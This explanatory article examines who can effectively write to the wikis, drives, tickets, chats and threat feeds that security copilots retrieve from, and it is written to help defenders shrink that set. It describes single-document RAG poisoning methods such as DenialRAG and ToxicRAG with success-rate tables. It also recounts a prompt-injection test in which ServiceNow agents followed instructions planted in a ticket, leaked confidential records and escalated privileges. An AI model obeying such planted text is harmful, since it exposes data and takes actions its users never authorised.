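# Who Can Write to the Sources a Security Copilot Reads

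## What a security copilot reads and what counts as writing to it

A security copilot is an AI assistant for security staff that retrieves text from sources the organisation already uses and draws on it to answer questions or take actions. These sources are wikis, ticket systems, shared drives, mailboxes, chat channels, code repositories, and threat intelligence feeds (reports and lists of hostile addresses, domains and files). An analyst looking at an alert can ask whether it belongs to an ongoing incident, whom to call about it, or what the company's procedure is for a stolen password. The copilot looks up the answers because a language model does not learn them in training.

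Anyone who can change the text a security copilot looks up can change its answer. They don't need access to the model, the copilot's settings or the analyst's account; editing a wiki page may be enough. How far a copilot can go wrong, through malice or error, depends largely on who can write to its sources.

### From source to answer

The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a body of text for passages relevant to the question and a language model writes an answer from them. It runs in four steps.

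1. An administrator connects a source, typically by giving the system the source's address and a credential to read it with.
2. A program copies the source's text into an index, the searchable copy from which the copilot retrieves passages. On the way it splits long documents into short passages. Usually it also runs each passage through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
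3. When an analyst asks a question, the retriever turns the question into a vector too, scores the stored passages by their closeness to it and takes the best few. Some systems combine this with ordinary keyword search.
4. The language model receives the question together with those passages and writes the answer.

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, put the procedure in one line:

*a* = *G*(*q*, *R*ₖ(*q*, *K*))

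Here *q* is the question, *K* the corpus (all the text in the index), *R*ₖ the retriever that picks the *k* best passages, and *G* the model that generates the answer *a*. The design is attractive because an organisation can change *K* at any time without retraining *G*. If the on-call rota changes on Monday and the index picks it up that day, the answers change that day too, but a false entry takes effect just as fast as a true one. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on these systems, singles out the corpus as a particularly exposed part, since many quite different attacks require only an added document.

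In the standard design, the retriever scores a passage only on how well it matches the question, regardless of who wrote it. A paragraph by the head of incident response gets no preference over one that a contractor typed into a ticket comment.

Some copilots call the source's own search function when a user asks a question, instead of searching an indexed copy, so an edit can reach the next answer without waiting for a synchronisation. The set of writers is nearly the same either way, because the model reads whatever people and programs have put into the source. An index adds the keys and roles that can change the copy directly.

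### Nominal and effective writers

A principal is anything that can hold permissions: a person, a group, a service account (an account a program signs in with), an application or an AI agent. Many sources attach an access control list (ACL) to each item that specifies which principals may do what with it.

The nominal writers of an item are the principals its own permission page shows as able to edit it. The effective writers are all the principals that can cause its text to change, including through groups, links, ownership, integrations and copying. The second set can be much larger than the first. For example, an invented wiki page called "Escalation contacts" has two nominal writers, an owner and a group called "SOC leads". The group contains eight people and a second group of twenty contractors. A script also rewrites the page's contact table every night from a spreadsheet that six more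 people can edit. The page therefore has 36 effective writers (the owner, 28 people through the two groups, the script's account and the six spreadsheet editors), not counting anyone else who can add members to the groups.

The write surface is the union of the effective writers of every item the copilot may retrieve for a given user. If *D*(*u*) is the set of items it may retrieve for user *u*, and *E*(*d*) the set of effective writers of item *d*, then

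*W*(*u*) = ⋃ *E*(*d*), taken over all *d* in *D*(*u*).

Because the write surface is a union, it is at least as large as the set of people who can write to the most open source. If a copilot reads a hundred carefully restricted procedures and one chat channel where the whole company can post, its write surface includes at least the whole company. Filtering by what the analyst may read removes items from *D*(*u*), but it doesn't change *E*(*d*) for the items that remain.

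*D*(*u*) also grows from day to day. Someone who cannot edit existing pages but can open a ticket in a connected ticket system becomes the writer of an item as soon as the copilot can retrieve that ticket. A count of writers must therefore include everyone who can create items in a connected source, as well as everyone who can edit existing ones.

### Connecting a source and writing inside one

The text that reaches a copilot depends on two separate permissions, one to connect a source and one to write in a source already connected. The copilot's vendor controls the permission to connect and documents it at length. The wiki, ticket system or chat service usually controls the permission to write, under rules that the copilot's administrator may never have seen.

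Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security teams, offers two ways to bring in an organisation's knowledge base. Microsoft uses that term for material such as wikis, policies, investigation procedures, historical data, query libraries and text from public repositories. The narrower way is file upload, in which an analyst adds documents of up to 3 MB each and 20 MB in total, switches them on for the session and mentions "uploaded files" in the prompt. According to Microsoft's *Add a source by uploading a file (Preview)*, an uploaded file is available only to the account that uploaded it. By default, all owners and contributors can upload files, but owners can turn the feature off for everyone.

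A bad upload therefore misleads only the person who uploaded it, who may well not have written it. If an analyst downloads a procedure from the wiki on Tuesday and uploads it to the copilot, the copy contains whatever anyone had put into the page by then. Later wiki edits don't change the uploaded copy, so, unlike with a live source, the list of people who could have shaped its text stops growing.

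A broader way to give Security Copilot documents is a plugin for Azure AI Search, Microsoft's service for building and searching indexes. Whoever sets it up enters the names of the search service, one index and three fields in that index, along with an API key, a secret string that authenticates one program to another. According to Microsoft's description of the form, that person also chooses whether the settings apply only to them or to everyone in the workspace. Microsoft's page on managing plugins says instead that each user sets up this plugin individually, so an organisation would do well to check how its own installation behaves. With the workspace setting, the copilot can use a single index to answer every analyst there. The form has no setting for who can write the indexed documents. If the index holds the company wiki, everyone who can edit the wiki can write to the copilot without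 needing a role in Security Copilot.

The plugin connects to only one index at a time, and it runs only if the prompt mentions Azure AI Search, so an analyst knows when an answer draws on the index. But Copilot shows the titles of the documents it used without linking to them, so an analyst who doubts an answer has to find the page by hand to see who last edited it.

The gap between the two permissions is easier to see in AI Assistant for Security, built by Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine and its user interface, Kibana. The assistant has a store of organisational knowledge called the Knowledge Base. According to Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base*, private entries affect only the current user, while global entries affect everyone in the same Kibana space (a partition of the interface with its own settings). Editing a global entry requires a special privilege,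 "Allow Changes to Global Entries". The restriction matters because a user can mark a global entry as required knowledge, and the assistant then receives it with every message.

An entry can be a short document or an entire index. An entry for an index contains little more than the index's name and directions on when and how to search it, and the privilege protects only that. The text in the index comes from elsewhere, through tools such as Elastic's content connectors, which copy material from GitHub, Jira, Teams, Google Drive, Slack, email and other services, and its crawler, which collects web pages on a schedule. The assistant can use new text once it is in the index.

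In its guide *Use AI Assistant's Knowledge Base to improve response quality*, Elastic suggests adding a Slack channel about ongoing incidents and a GitHub repository of threat-hunting playbooks to the assistant's knowledge base. The GitHub connector takes in issues and pull requests (proposed changes) as well as text files, so it can also bring in discussion of the playbooks.

The access needed to write something this assistant reads depends on the source. Changing the global note on the on-call rota requires a Kibana account with the privilege to edit shared entries. Commenting on the rota in the incident channel requires permission to post there. Writing a Jira ticket or a GitHub issue requires only the relevant rights in Jira or GitHub, not a Kibana account. An administrator who lists the holders of Elastic's privilege will correctly identify who may edit shared entries, but will miss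 many of the people who can write what the assistant reads.

Elastic has since deprecated this assistant in favour of Agent Builder, a platform for AI agents that choose and run tools by themselves. Agent Builder is now the default chat across Kibana, according to Elastic's *AI chat experiences*, although in some versions security customers still have to switch to it themselves. It has no Knowledge Base and, according to Elastic's *Compare Agent Builder and AI Assistant*, cannot read the old entries, so the privilege that protected global entries does not control what the new agents read. The model still receives the same kinds of source, partly through live queries and partly through indices.

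An agent makes live queries through a newer type of connector, which calls the outside service during the conversation. The agent picks an action, such as a search, and fills in the search terms itself. Elastic's *Data and context sources connectors* lists what agents can reach this way, including Slack and Teams messages, Jira issues, code and issues on GitHub, Confluence and SharePoint pages, ServiceNow records, Zendesk tickets, and mail in Outlook and Gmail. The threat feeds include MISP and AlienVault OTX, and Elastic describes the intelligence in OTX as community-driven. The tool behind these calls needed an experimental setting in versions 9.4 and 9.5, but not from 9.6 onward or on Elastic's Serverless service.

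A new Elastic agent starts with no connectors and can run only those that somebody assigns to it, whereas in earlier versions any agent could run any connector in the space. According to Elastic, assigning a connector requires permission to edit the agent and full rights over connectors. This limits which services an agent consults, but not who can post in Slack.

The other route is through Elasticsearch itself, whose indices agents can search with a built-in tool. With Elastic's *Index search tools*, an administrator can also point an agent at particular indices by giving a name pattern. A new agent can search an index that a content connector filled for the old assistant. Wildcard patterns make the two permissions harder to separate. If an agent searches everything whose name begins with "threat-intel-", then anyone who creates an index with such a name has in effect connected a source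 without opening the agent's settings. Elastic advises against very broad patterns, but the reason it gives is that they return more data than the model can process.

Agents can also read cases, which are Elastic's records of investigations, and every comment on them, so colleagues who comment on a case are writing to the agent. Administrators can add tools from external servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside tools, and the text from those tools comes from whoever supplies the server. Elastic describes combining agents with automated workflows that isolate a computer from the network, open a case or notify people, so a false passage could lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong answer.

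### How much one document can do

A large write surface is more worrying if a few edits are enough to shift an answer. Early experiments used several edits per question. PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025), for example, inserted five documents for each question it attacked. Each document combined text that made it look relevant to the question with a false claim for the model to repeat. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) give the attack's reported success rate as 69 to 99 percent on three public question sets. They also tested the original poisoned documents against the full corpus of one set, Natural Questions, which has 2.68 million passages. With a different retriever and different models, they measured 79 percent success. The size of the corpus gave little protection because the model sees only the few passages that best match the question.

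Newer attacks need only one document, and DenialRAG is among the latest. Zhurekbay and colleagues model an attacker who knows a question, its correct answer and the wrong answer to plant, and who can add one document of at most 100 words. The attacker can't see the retriever, the model or the rest of the corpus. A language model drafts the passage in four parts: it states the wrong answer, includes the names and terms from the question, names the correct answer and explains it as a common mistake, and closes by appealing to some record or institution. In their example, the question is how many episodes the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The right answer is 23, but the planted passage gives 24 and attributes the lower figure to summaries that counted a two-part finale once. The attacker then puts the question in front of the passage, which helps the retriever find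 it.

The team tested this on 100 questions from each of three public sets, using only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. For each question, the model received the five best-matching passages. They compared the attack with four other ways of writing the single document. PoisonedRAG, cut down to one document, simply states the wrong answer, and PIA-direct states it as an injected instruction. AuthChain adds invented expert citations, and CorruptRAG-AK presents the right answer as outdated. The table shows the percentage of attacks on Natural Questions that Zhurekbay and colleagues report as successful.

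| Model | DenialRAG | PoisonedRAG (one document) | PIA-direct | AuthChain | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89 | 68 | 50 | 87 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 56 | 84 | 83 | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 49 | 86 | 73 | 79 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 50 | 84 | 65 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 33 | 41 | 51 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 55 | 92 | 60 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 46 | 54 | 38 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60 | 49 | 34 | 48 | 60 |

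No single wording works best in every case, and newer models are not reliably safer. Across the three sets of questions, an attacker who picked the best of the five documents for each model would have succeeded between 41 percent (GPT-4o on MS-MARCO) and 99 percent (GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA) of the time. That range is too wide to apply any one figure to an untested model.

The scoring favors the attacker because it counts a success whenever the wrong answer appears anywhere in the reply, so a model that wrote "23, although one source gives 24" would count as fooled. When the researchers removed the denial and left a passage that only asserted the wrong answer, the average success rate over four models was still 58.5 percent on Natural Questions, 64.2 on HotpotQA and 52.0 on MS-MARCO. Even with the generous scoring, this result matters for a copilot with many writers, because a colleague who writes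 down something wrong in good faith might have a similar effect.

Defences that act after retrieval help unevenly. RobustRAG, which has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then takes a vote, cut DenialRAG's success rate on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B from 89 to 17 percent, but left it at 42 percent on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B. AstuteRAG has the model weigh the passages against its own knowledge. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate from 69 to 8 percent with GPT-5.2, but only from 89 to 77 percent with Mistral-7B. This method presumably needs a model that already knows the answer. A model is likely to know facts about television series but not the name of tonight's duty officer, so the method may protect a security copilot less well than it did in these tests. None of these teams tested private documents.

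Mohanty and colleagues built a defence that also screens documents on entry. With all its layers running, one poisoned passage among five still succeeded for 13 percent of questions, and two succeeded for 42 percent. An attacker who changed only the formatting got all 500 test documents past the entry screen. The full defence then did no better than having none, as attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time with it and 56 percent without it.

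*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also allows one document per question, about 220 words long by default. The document is written like a news report that presents the correct answer as outdated, describes invented events that changed it, and lists authorities who supposedly agree. A language model writes a draft, answers the question from that draft alone, and revises the draft if it doesn't give the intended wrong answer. Against four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters), the attack succeeded for 86 to 91 percent of questions on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent on MS-MARCO. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the reply had adopted the false claim, which is a stricter test than looking for a string of characters.

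However, the corpora were tiny. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed between 115 and 127 genuine passages along with all 100 poisoned documents, so nearly half of the index was false. For MS-MARCO, they indexed 9,139 genuine passages, so about one percent was false, and the success rate was lowest there. Each figure also comes from a single run. A separate run on Natural Questions with the same model, retriever and settings gave a success rate of 71 percent, compared with 88 percent in the main run. The finding that a single document can be enough still holds, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

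In both studies, the attacker has to know the question in advance. That is not much of an obstacle in a security team, because the questions repeat. Elastic's guide gives "Who should I contact to escalate this potential threat?" as a typical question, and an insider could guess the wording of many others.

All these researchers assume that an attacker can write to the corpus, and they placed the false documents there themselves. Zhurekbay and colleagues use their single insertion to represent an edit to a public page, or a contribution to a company's knowledge base by an insider or outside party. Lu and colleagues let their attacker add documents but not alter existing ones, and they treat whether a given deployment grants such access as out of scope. Neither team counted the people, accounts and integrations with write access in any real organisation.

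## Who can edit wikis and shared drives

A person can get edit access to a page or file through a direct grant, a group, a group inside that group, inheritance from a site or folder, a sharing link, ownership, or an administrator's role. The item's permission page usually names the people with direct grants, but it lists a group as one line, whatever its size, and may leave out administrators. SharePoint, Microsoft's service for team websites and document libraries, has all of these routes.

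### Groups and inheritance in SharePoint

A new team site comes with three groups, according to Microsoft: Owners have full control, Members can edit and Visitors can read. Folders and files on the site inherit these rights unless someone gives them their own. By default, the site also belongs to a Microsoft 365 group, a membership list shared with a mailbox, a calendar and often a team in Microsoft Teams. Owners of this group become site owners and its members become site members, according to Microsoft's *Sharing and permissions in the SharePoint modern experience*. The group has no view-only level, so a manager who joins the team in Teams just to follow the conversation can edit the runbooks (step-by-step response procedures) on its site.

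A site owner can also add people or whole groups directly to the site's own Members group, so the membership list in Teams is still not the full list of editors. Those groups can contain other groups. Microsoft advises against nesting security groups this way, but only because it can slow the service down. Sites for private and shared Teams channels are simpler because they take their permissions from the channel, which SharePoint can display but not change.

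A single file's permission page is the sharing dialog that opens from the Share button. According to Microsoft's *See who a file is shared with in OneDrive or SharePoint*, it lists people and groups with their permissions, the file's links, and any links that come from a parent folder. A badge marks people from outside the organisation. Direct grants are therefore easy to check, but you can't tell much about who is in a group from its name. The Church of England's St Albans Diocese tells users of the older dialog that people with group access don't appear on its People tab, and that anyone who wants to know who is in a security group has to raise a support ticket.

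Even a named person's row can understate their access. Someone listed as "Can view" can still edit if a group or link allows it, because people keep the highest permission they have been given. The dialog shows a warning when the file's main link gives a person more access than their row shows. Microsoft doesn't mention a similar warning for groups, folders or other links.

Another permission, "Can review," lets people add comments and suggestions to Word documents and some other file types. If the indexing program copies comments or suggested changes along with the rest of the document, reviewers can also write text that the copilot reads.

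### When a team site is public

SharePoint has a special group called "Everyone except external users", which doesn't appear in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Every account that an administrator adds to the organisation joins it automatically. By default, this group has the Edit permission level on public team sites connected to a Microsoft 365 group. Microsoft says customers cannot change this default.

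A security team that wants the rest of the company to read its procedures may set its site to "Public" without realizing that this makes every employee an editor. The team can avoid this by keeping the site private and giving "Everyone except external users" read-only access. It can also use a communication site, a type of SharePoint site for publishing to a large audience. A communication site isn't connected to a Microsoft 365 group, and it normally has a few members who write and many visitors who read.

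### Sharing links

A link can give access to a file or to a folder and everything in it. Microsoft lists four scopes that determine who can use the link. A separate setting determines whether those people can view or edit.

| Scope | Who can use the link | Effect of forwarding it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Whoever has it, without signing in | The recipient gains access |
| People in your organisation | Signed-in staff, but not guests | Any member of staff who receives it gains access |
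| People with existing access | People who already have access by another route | None |
| Specific people | People the sender has named, after they sign in | None |

People can forward Anyone and organisation links, and the links work for any recipient within the scope. An organisation link with edit rights lets employees edit the file only once they have the link. Microsoft explains that the file won't appear in their search results or in Copilot until they open the link. This limits accidental reading, but an employee who finds the link in a two-year-old message can open it and change the file immediately. The people who can edit through the link now are those who have it, but the potential editors are everyone who could get it, which for an organisation link means the entire staff.

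Users of Anyone links are even harder to count, because they don't sign in and nobody can audit their access. Microsoft says that SharePoint and OneDrive (its personal file storage) both allow these links by default at the organisation level. Individual SharePoint sites have stricter defaults. Team sites with a Microsoft 365 group allow sharing with guests who sign in, and most other types allow sharing only within the organisation, but Microsoft lists Anyone as the default for OneDrive. Under these defaults, someone with an Anyone link could edit an analyst's draft runbook in OneDrive without signing in, but couldn't if the file were on the team's site. An administrator can prevent this by limiting Anyone links to viewing.

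The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes checklists for secure configuration, recommends View as the default permission for sharing links, reasoning that people then have to choose deliberately to let others edit. Microsoft 365's own default is Edit, according to Maester's *CIS.M365.7.2.11*, an automated check for this item in the CIS benchmark for Microsoft 365. With that default, someone who sends a colleague a runbook to read also lets them change it, quite possibly without noticing. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also requires View as the default in its baseline. *MS.SHAREPOINT.2.2v1*, a check for that baseline by the security company Tenable, gives the aim as preventing "unintended or malicious modification".

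Neither recommendation stops anyone from choosing Edit, and changing a default doesn't affect existing links. According to Microsoft's *MC1242772*, a notice to administrators about a 2026 change, organisation links have no expiry date unless an administrator sets a policy.

Microsoft's *MC1454378* (2026) describes a redesign of sharing in which every file and folder has one main link, the "hero link". The redesign is due to reach all customers by the end of November 2026. By default, the main link's audience is "Only people added", which gives nobody new access, and its permission is view. This is safer than the old arrangement, but the setting CIS recommends no longer covers the main link. The setting still applies to older kinds of links, which keep working and appear in the dialog under "Other links". An organisation that left the old default at Edit for years may have many of these.

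The hero link's address stays the same when someone widens its audience, so copies shared earlier can expose the file to more people. Suppose an analyst has pasted a runbook's link into dozens of tickets, where it works only for the team. If a colleague later sets it to "People in your organisation" with edit rights, any employee who finds one of those old copies can edit the runbook. An owner can stop the old copies from working by replacing the link, but Microsoft notes that this doesn't remove access people have by other routes.

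### Owners, administrators and people who control groups

Owners can edit and can decide who else can. A OneDrive file has one owner, while a team site has a group of owners, any of whom can add members or switch the site from private to public. The sharing dialog lists the Owners group but doesn't show the access its members could grant later.

Editors can also add more editors. According to Microsoft, people with edit rights can share the items they can reach unless an owner turns this off for the file or folder. Sharing a folder also shares the files and subfolders inside it, so an editor who shares "Runbooks" to give someone one procedure gives them access to every procedure in the folder. Owners can stop individual items from inheriting the folder's permissions. By default, however, guests need full control of an item before they can share it outside the organisation.

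Administrators have power over every file, although Microsoft's description of what the dialog shows doesn't mention them. A site administrator has full control of the site and can appoint other site administrators. A SharePoint administrator manages the settings of all sites, and a global administrator has the same powers and many more.

Some people with no rights on the site can make themselves editors. If a security group has edit rights, whoever manages its membership can add an account to it, including their own. This person may work on the service desk or in another company's account team and may never have opened the runbook. They still meet the definition of an effective writer, though they need one more step than an ordinary editor, and that step may leave a separate record.

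### From one runbook to its editors

An invented example shows how these routes add up. A security team keeps a Word document called "Stolen password runbook" in a folder on its private team site. The company has 2,000 staff accounts. The sharing dialog for the document shows:

- the site's Owners and Members groups, both able to edit;
- a former project manager with "Can edit";
- a service desk lead with "Can view";
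- a hero link that works only for people already added;
- under "Other links", an old link from the parent folder that lets anyone in the organisation edit.

To turn this dialog into a list of people, someone has to look up each group's members, find out where the old link has been shared, and ask who administers the site. The table shows the result. Each row counts only people not counted in the rows above it.

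| Route | What the dialog shows | New editors | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of the Microsoft 365 group | The name of the site's Owners group | 3 | 3 |
| Members of the Microsoft 365 group | The name of the site's Members group | 14 | 17 |
| An on-call security group inside the site's Members group | Nothing separate | 4 | 21 |
| A group of contractors inside the on-call group | Nothing separate | 22 | 43 |
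| Direct grant to the former project manager | The person's name | 1 | 44 |
| The folder link, which someone posted in a Teams channel | The link and who has used it | 40 | 84 |
| Site administrators | Nothing | 2 | 86 |
| SharePoint and global administrators | Nothing | 4 | 90 |
| People who manage the contractor group | Nothing | 2 | 92 |

The runbook has 92 human editors, not counting any software with edit rights. The project manager, who left the team some time ago, is the only one the dialog lists as an editor, apart from people who have already used the link. The service desk lead can also edit, as a member of the Teams channel, although the dialog lists that person as "Can view".

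The figure of 92 assumes that the old link has stayed in the channel. Anyone there could forward it to any of the 2,000 staff. The 22 contractors have guest accounts and get their rights from the group instead, so the upper limit is 2,022 people. If an owner makes the site public, all of them can edit immediately without the link.

Deleting the old link would remove 40 editors. Taking the contractors out of the on-call group would remove another 24, including the two people who manage the contractor group, who would also lose access. The team would presumably have named at least some of the remaining 28 if asked who edits its runbooks.

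### Confluence

Confluence, Atlassian's wiki, groups pages into spaces. Atlassian is replacing individual permissions with roles. *What are Confluence's roles?* describes four defaults: an Admin manages everything in the space, a Manager manages people and content, a Collaborator adds and edits content, and a Viewer can read and comment. If a copilot's connector copies comments as well as pages, Viewers can also add to what the copilot reads.

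Confluence administrators decide who can edit new spaces by choosing which groups receive which roles. They can also give a role to "All Confluence users", which automatically includes everyone with access to the product. Atlassian's *Set default access for all new spaces created* calls these defaults a recommended starting point. A space's admins and managers can later add all users, or raise them from Viewer to Collaborator. Atlassian's *Change who can find content and what they can do with it* describes permissions as "open by default". People can restrict individual pages, except on the free plan, where a runbook is open to everyone who can edit the space.

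Confluence users get the combined rights of every grant that applies to them, as in SharePoint. Atlassian's *What are user classes?* gives the example of a space where all users are Collaborators and an administrator has listed certain people as Viewers, who can still edit. An administrator who makes the sales department Viewers to protect a page of escalation contacts will not stop them from editing it as long as all users are Collaborators.

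Confluence makes this somewhat easier to check than SharePoint does. The Users table in a space's settings shows each source of a person's access, according to Atlassian's *FAQ* on the new roles. For a single page, the 2026 share dialog lists everyone the page has been specifically shared with. If the page's general access is "Open", people can also get in through the space, and a reader has to go to the space settings to find them. In Data Center, the edition that customers run on their own servers, people also need a special permission to see who is in a group, as Atlassian's *Global Permissions Overview* explains.

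The move to roles could change who can edit. Existing sites have a transition period during which old combinations of permissions continue under the label "Custom access". When it ends, Confluence gives every person and group still on Custom access a fallback role that administrators choose. If administrators choose Collaborator, people who could only read a space will be able to edit it. Atlassian advises administrators to check the fallback role's permissions beforehand.

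Confluence guests are people from outside the organisation, such as contractors, and each can access only one space. By default they can view and add pages, comment and attach files, according to Atlassian's *What can guests see and do in Confluence?*. When Atlassian (2022) introduced the feature, it said that guests could also edit content in their space unless a space admin restricted them. They cannot change permissions. Atlassian allows up to five free guests for each paid user, so a company with 400 paid users could have as many as 2,000 guests if its site's overall user limit allowed it. Administrators can choose a default space that all new guests join, and it would be unwise to connect that space to a security copilot. Atlassian's *Assign space access to guests* also warns customers to keep guests out of default groups such as "confluence-users", which may have rights across many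 spaces.

Anonymous Confluence users, meaning anyone on the internet, have no access to a space until someone turns it on. At first they can only view the space, but a space admin can raise their role to Collaborator, as Atlassian's *Make a space public with anonymous access* describes, which lets them edit without logging in. New Confluence sites also require a site-wide setting to be on. On older sites, a space admin can open a space on their own unless a Confluence administrator has turned on the site-wide control. Public links to single pages are safer because they only ever allow viewing.

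Confluence limits resharing in a way that the SharePoint documentation doesn't describe. People who manage access to a space can't assign a role with permissions they don't have, unless they are product administrators. On a page, someone who can't manage access can use the share dialog only to notify colleagues. So a Collaborator who wants to add another editor normally has to ask someone who manages access, while an ordinary editor in SharePoint can share the file directly.

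### Google Drive

In Google Drive, a file in My Drive belongs to the person who created it, and only that person can edit it at first. Editors whom the owner adds can invite others and change permissions unless the owner turns this off. A file in a shared drive belongs to the organisation, and every member of the drive has access to it.

A new shared drive has one member, its creator, who is a Manager, so it starts out more closed than a public SharePoint team site or a Confluence space where all users are Collaborators. The number of editors can grow quickly, because new members become Content managers by default and can edit, move and delete files. To give a new member read access only, the person adding them has to choose Viewer or Commenter instead. Only Managers can add members to the whole drive, but people with lesser roles can share individual files with non-members if the drive's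 settings permit.

Links in Google Drive work much as they do in SharePoint. General access to a file can be restricted to named people, open to the organisation, or open to anyone with the link, and the person sharing it separately chooses Viewer, Commenter or Editor. If a document is set to "Anyone with the link" and Editor, people can change it without signing in. Guests can also have edit rights if the organisation allows sharing with outsiders. Google groups can be members of a shared drive and can contain other groups. Some organisations let employees join certain groups without approval. If one of those groups has edit rights on a drive, any employee can join it and edit the drive's runbooks.

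### Who did edit and who could

All three products keep a history of changes to each page or document, with the account that made each one. The history is accurate but omits anyone who has edit rights and hasn't used them, so it isn't a complete list of who can write to the page. If five people have edited the stolen password runbook since the team wrote it, the other 87 with edit rights can still change it. If an attacker took over one of those 87 accounts, the account would first appear in the history with the false entry.

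The account in the history may also be a poor guide to where the text came from. Someone using an Anyone link has not signed in, so there is no name to record. In Confluence Data Center, members of the "confluence-administrators" group cannot edit existing pages, but Atlassian says they can restore earlier versions. An administrator who restored an earlier version of a contacts page could bring back a telephone number that the team had removed because it was wrong. The history would show who restored the page, but that person may not have typed the number.

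Page history can help a team shorten the list of editors. If someone has been able to edit a runbook for three years but never has, the team can probably switch that person to view-only access without disrupting anyone's work. In SharePoint, the team also has to check groups and sharing links, because these may still let the person edit.

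## Who can write through tickets, mail, chat, code repositories and threat feeds

Some sources exist to collect text from people who have no edit rights in them. A help desk takes messages from customers and staff, and a community threat feed depends on reports from people its operator has never met. A list of accounts with edit rights is hard to compile even for a shared document, and for these sources it would also leave out most of the people who write to them.

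The table shows the minimum an outsider needs to add text in a common set-up, and what review that text goes through before a copilot's connector can copy it. Individual installations may be stricter.

| Source | Least an outsider needs | Review beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox that opens tickets | An email address | Usually just a spam filter |
| Phishing reports | One employee's email address, and that employee's report | None beyond the mail filter |
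| Chat channel with guests | An invitation | None |
| Issues on a public code repository | A free account | None |
| Crawled web page | A page or comment box on a site the crawler visits | Whatever the site does |
| AlienVault OTX, an open threat feed | A free account | None that its operator describes |
| MISP, a network of threat-sharing servers | Membership through an accepted organisation | Up to the organisation that publishes |

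A review helps only if it happens before the source stores the text. When an analyst reviews and closes a bogus ticket, the ticket stays in the system, and a connector may copy it with the others.

### Tickets and mail

Companies usually pay for help desk software by the number of staff who handle tickets, so the people who open tickets don't need a licence. If the help desk takes requests by email, they may not need an account either. The software turns each message into a ticket, with the subject line as the title and the body as the description. If the mailbox accepts mail from anyone, then anyone who knows or guesses the address can create a ticket. Restricting intake to known senders keeps out most strangers, but a stranger can still forge a known sender's address unless the mail system checks where messages come from.

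When someone replies to a ticket's notification email, many help desks add the reply to the ticket as a comment. A supplier who was once copied on a ticket may therefore still be able to comment on it months later.

Phishing reports let attackers put text into a security team's tickets. Many companies give staff a button that sends a suspicious email to the security team, and software then opens a ticket or case containing the message. Nobody checks the message first, because the report is itself a request to check it. The attacker needs one employee's address, a message that gets past the mail filter, and an employee who correctly reports it.

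On the day of the report, everyone involved knows that a criminal may have written the message. The greater risk probably comes later. Suppose the message claimed to be from a supplier and announced a new security contact. Three months later, a different analyst asks the copilot whom to call at that supplier, and the retriever returns the old ticket because it closely matches the question. If the indexing program split the ticket into short passages, the one with the false telephone number may not include the first analyst's verdict that the message was a fraud.

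### A ticket that steered an administrator's agent

In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security tools for cloud software, published a test of this kind of attack on ServiceNow, a platform many large companies use for tickets and internal requests. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, used two ready-made agents from Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features. One reads and summarises incident tickets. The other can read, create and update tickets and many related records. Costello put both in a chat channel that only an administrator could use.

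Costello then created an account that could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He used it to open a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, it followed the instructions, bringing in the second agent to do what it couldn't do alone. The second agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where the low-privileged account could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads) was on throughout. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records out of the system.

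Several defaults made this possible. Both available language models let agents find one another. ServiceNow automatically grouped agents in the same channel into a team, and marked each one as discoverable when an administrator published it. By default, an agent also acts with the rights of the person who started the conversation. Here the agents were using an administrator's rights, so the ticket's text could cause actions that its author, who had almost no rights, could not take directly.

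The attack works only if the agents' tools can run without a person approving each step. Costello therefore recommends requiring approval for tools that change records or send email, and putting agents with different duties in separate teams. These measures limit what an agent can do after reading a hostile ticket, but they would not stop the first agent from summarising the ticket wrongly, which is the more common danger for a copilot that only answers questions.

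ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended. The Hacker News reported that ServiceNow has since updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. The test shows that the attack is possible, but AppOmni doesn't say how often it succeeded or how many customers had set up their agents in a similar way. AppOmni also sells a product that watches for such attacks. Still, ServiceNow customers routinely give ordinary staff the permission Costello started from.

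A separate flaw, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher, didn't require an account. Someone who had not signed in could impersonate a ServiceNow user and do whatever that user could do, according to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026). The attacker needed only an employee's email address, according to *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026). ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer for certain chat connections, and the address was enough to link an outsider to an account. A list of ServiceNow account holders would therefore not have included everyone able to use the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow fixed most of the installations it hosts on 30 October 2025 and supplied patches for the others, and it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before then, according to CyberScoop.

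### Chat guests, public repositories and crawled pages

Slack and Microsoft Teams let companies invite guests into channels. An outsider needs an invitation, but once they join, their messages appear immediately, like anyone else's. Two companies can also share a channel, and the partner company may then be able to add its own staff.

Incident channels need particular care because people outside the company may be able to post in them. During a serious breach, a company may bring in outside investigators, lawyers and the supplier whose product failed, and adding them to the channel is the quickest way to keep them informed. The channel is also an obvious source for a copilot because it holds the latest news of the incident. If nobody removes the guests afterwards, they can still post there when the next incident begins.

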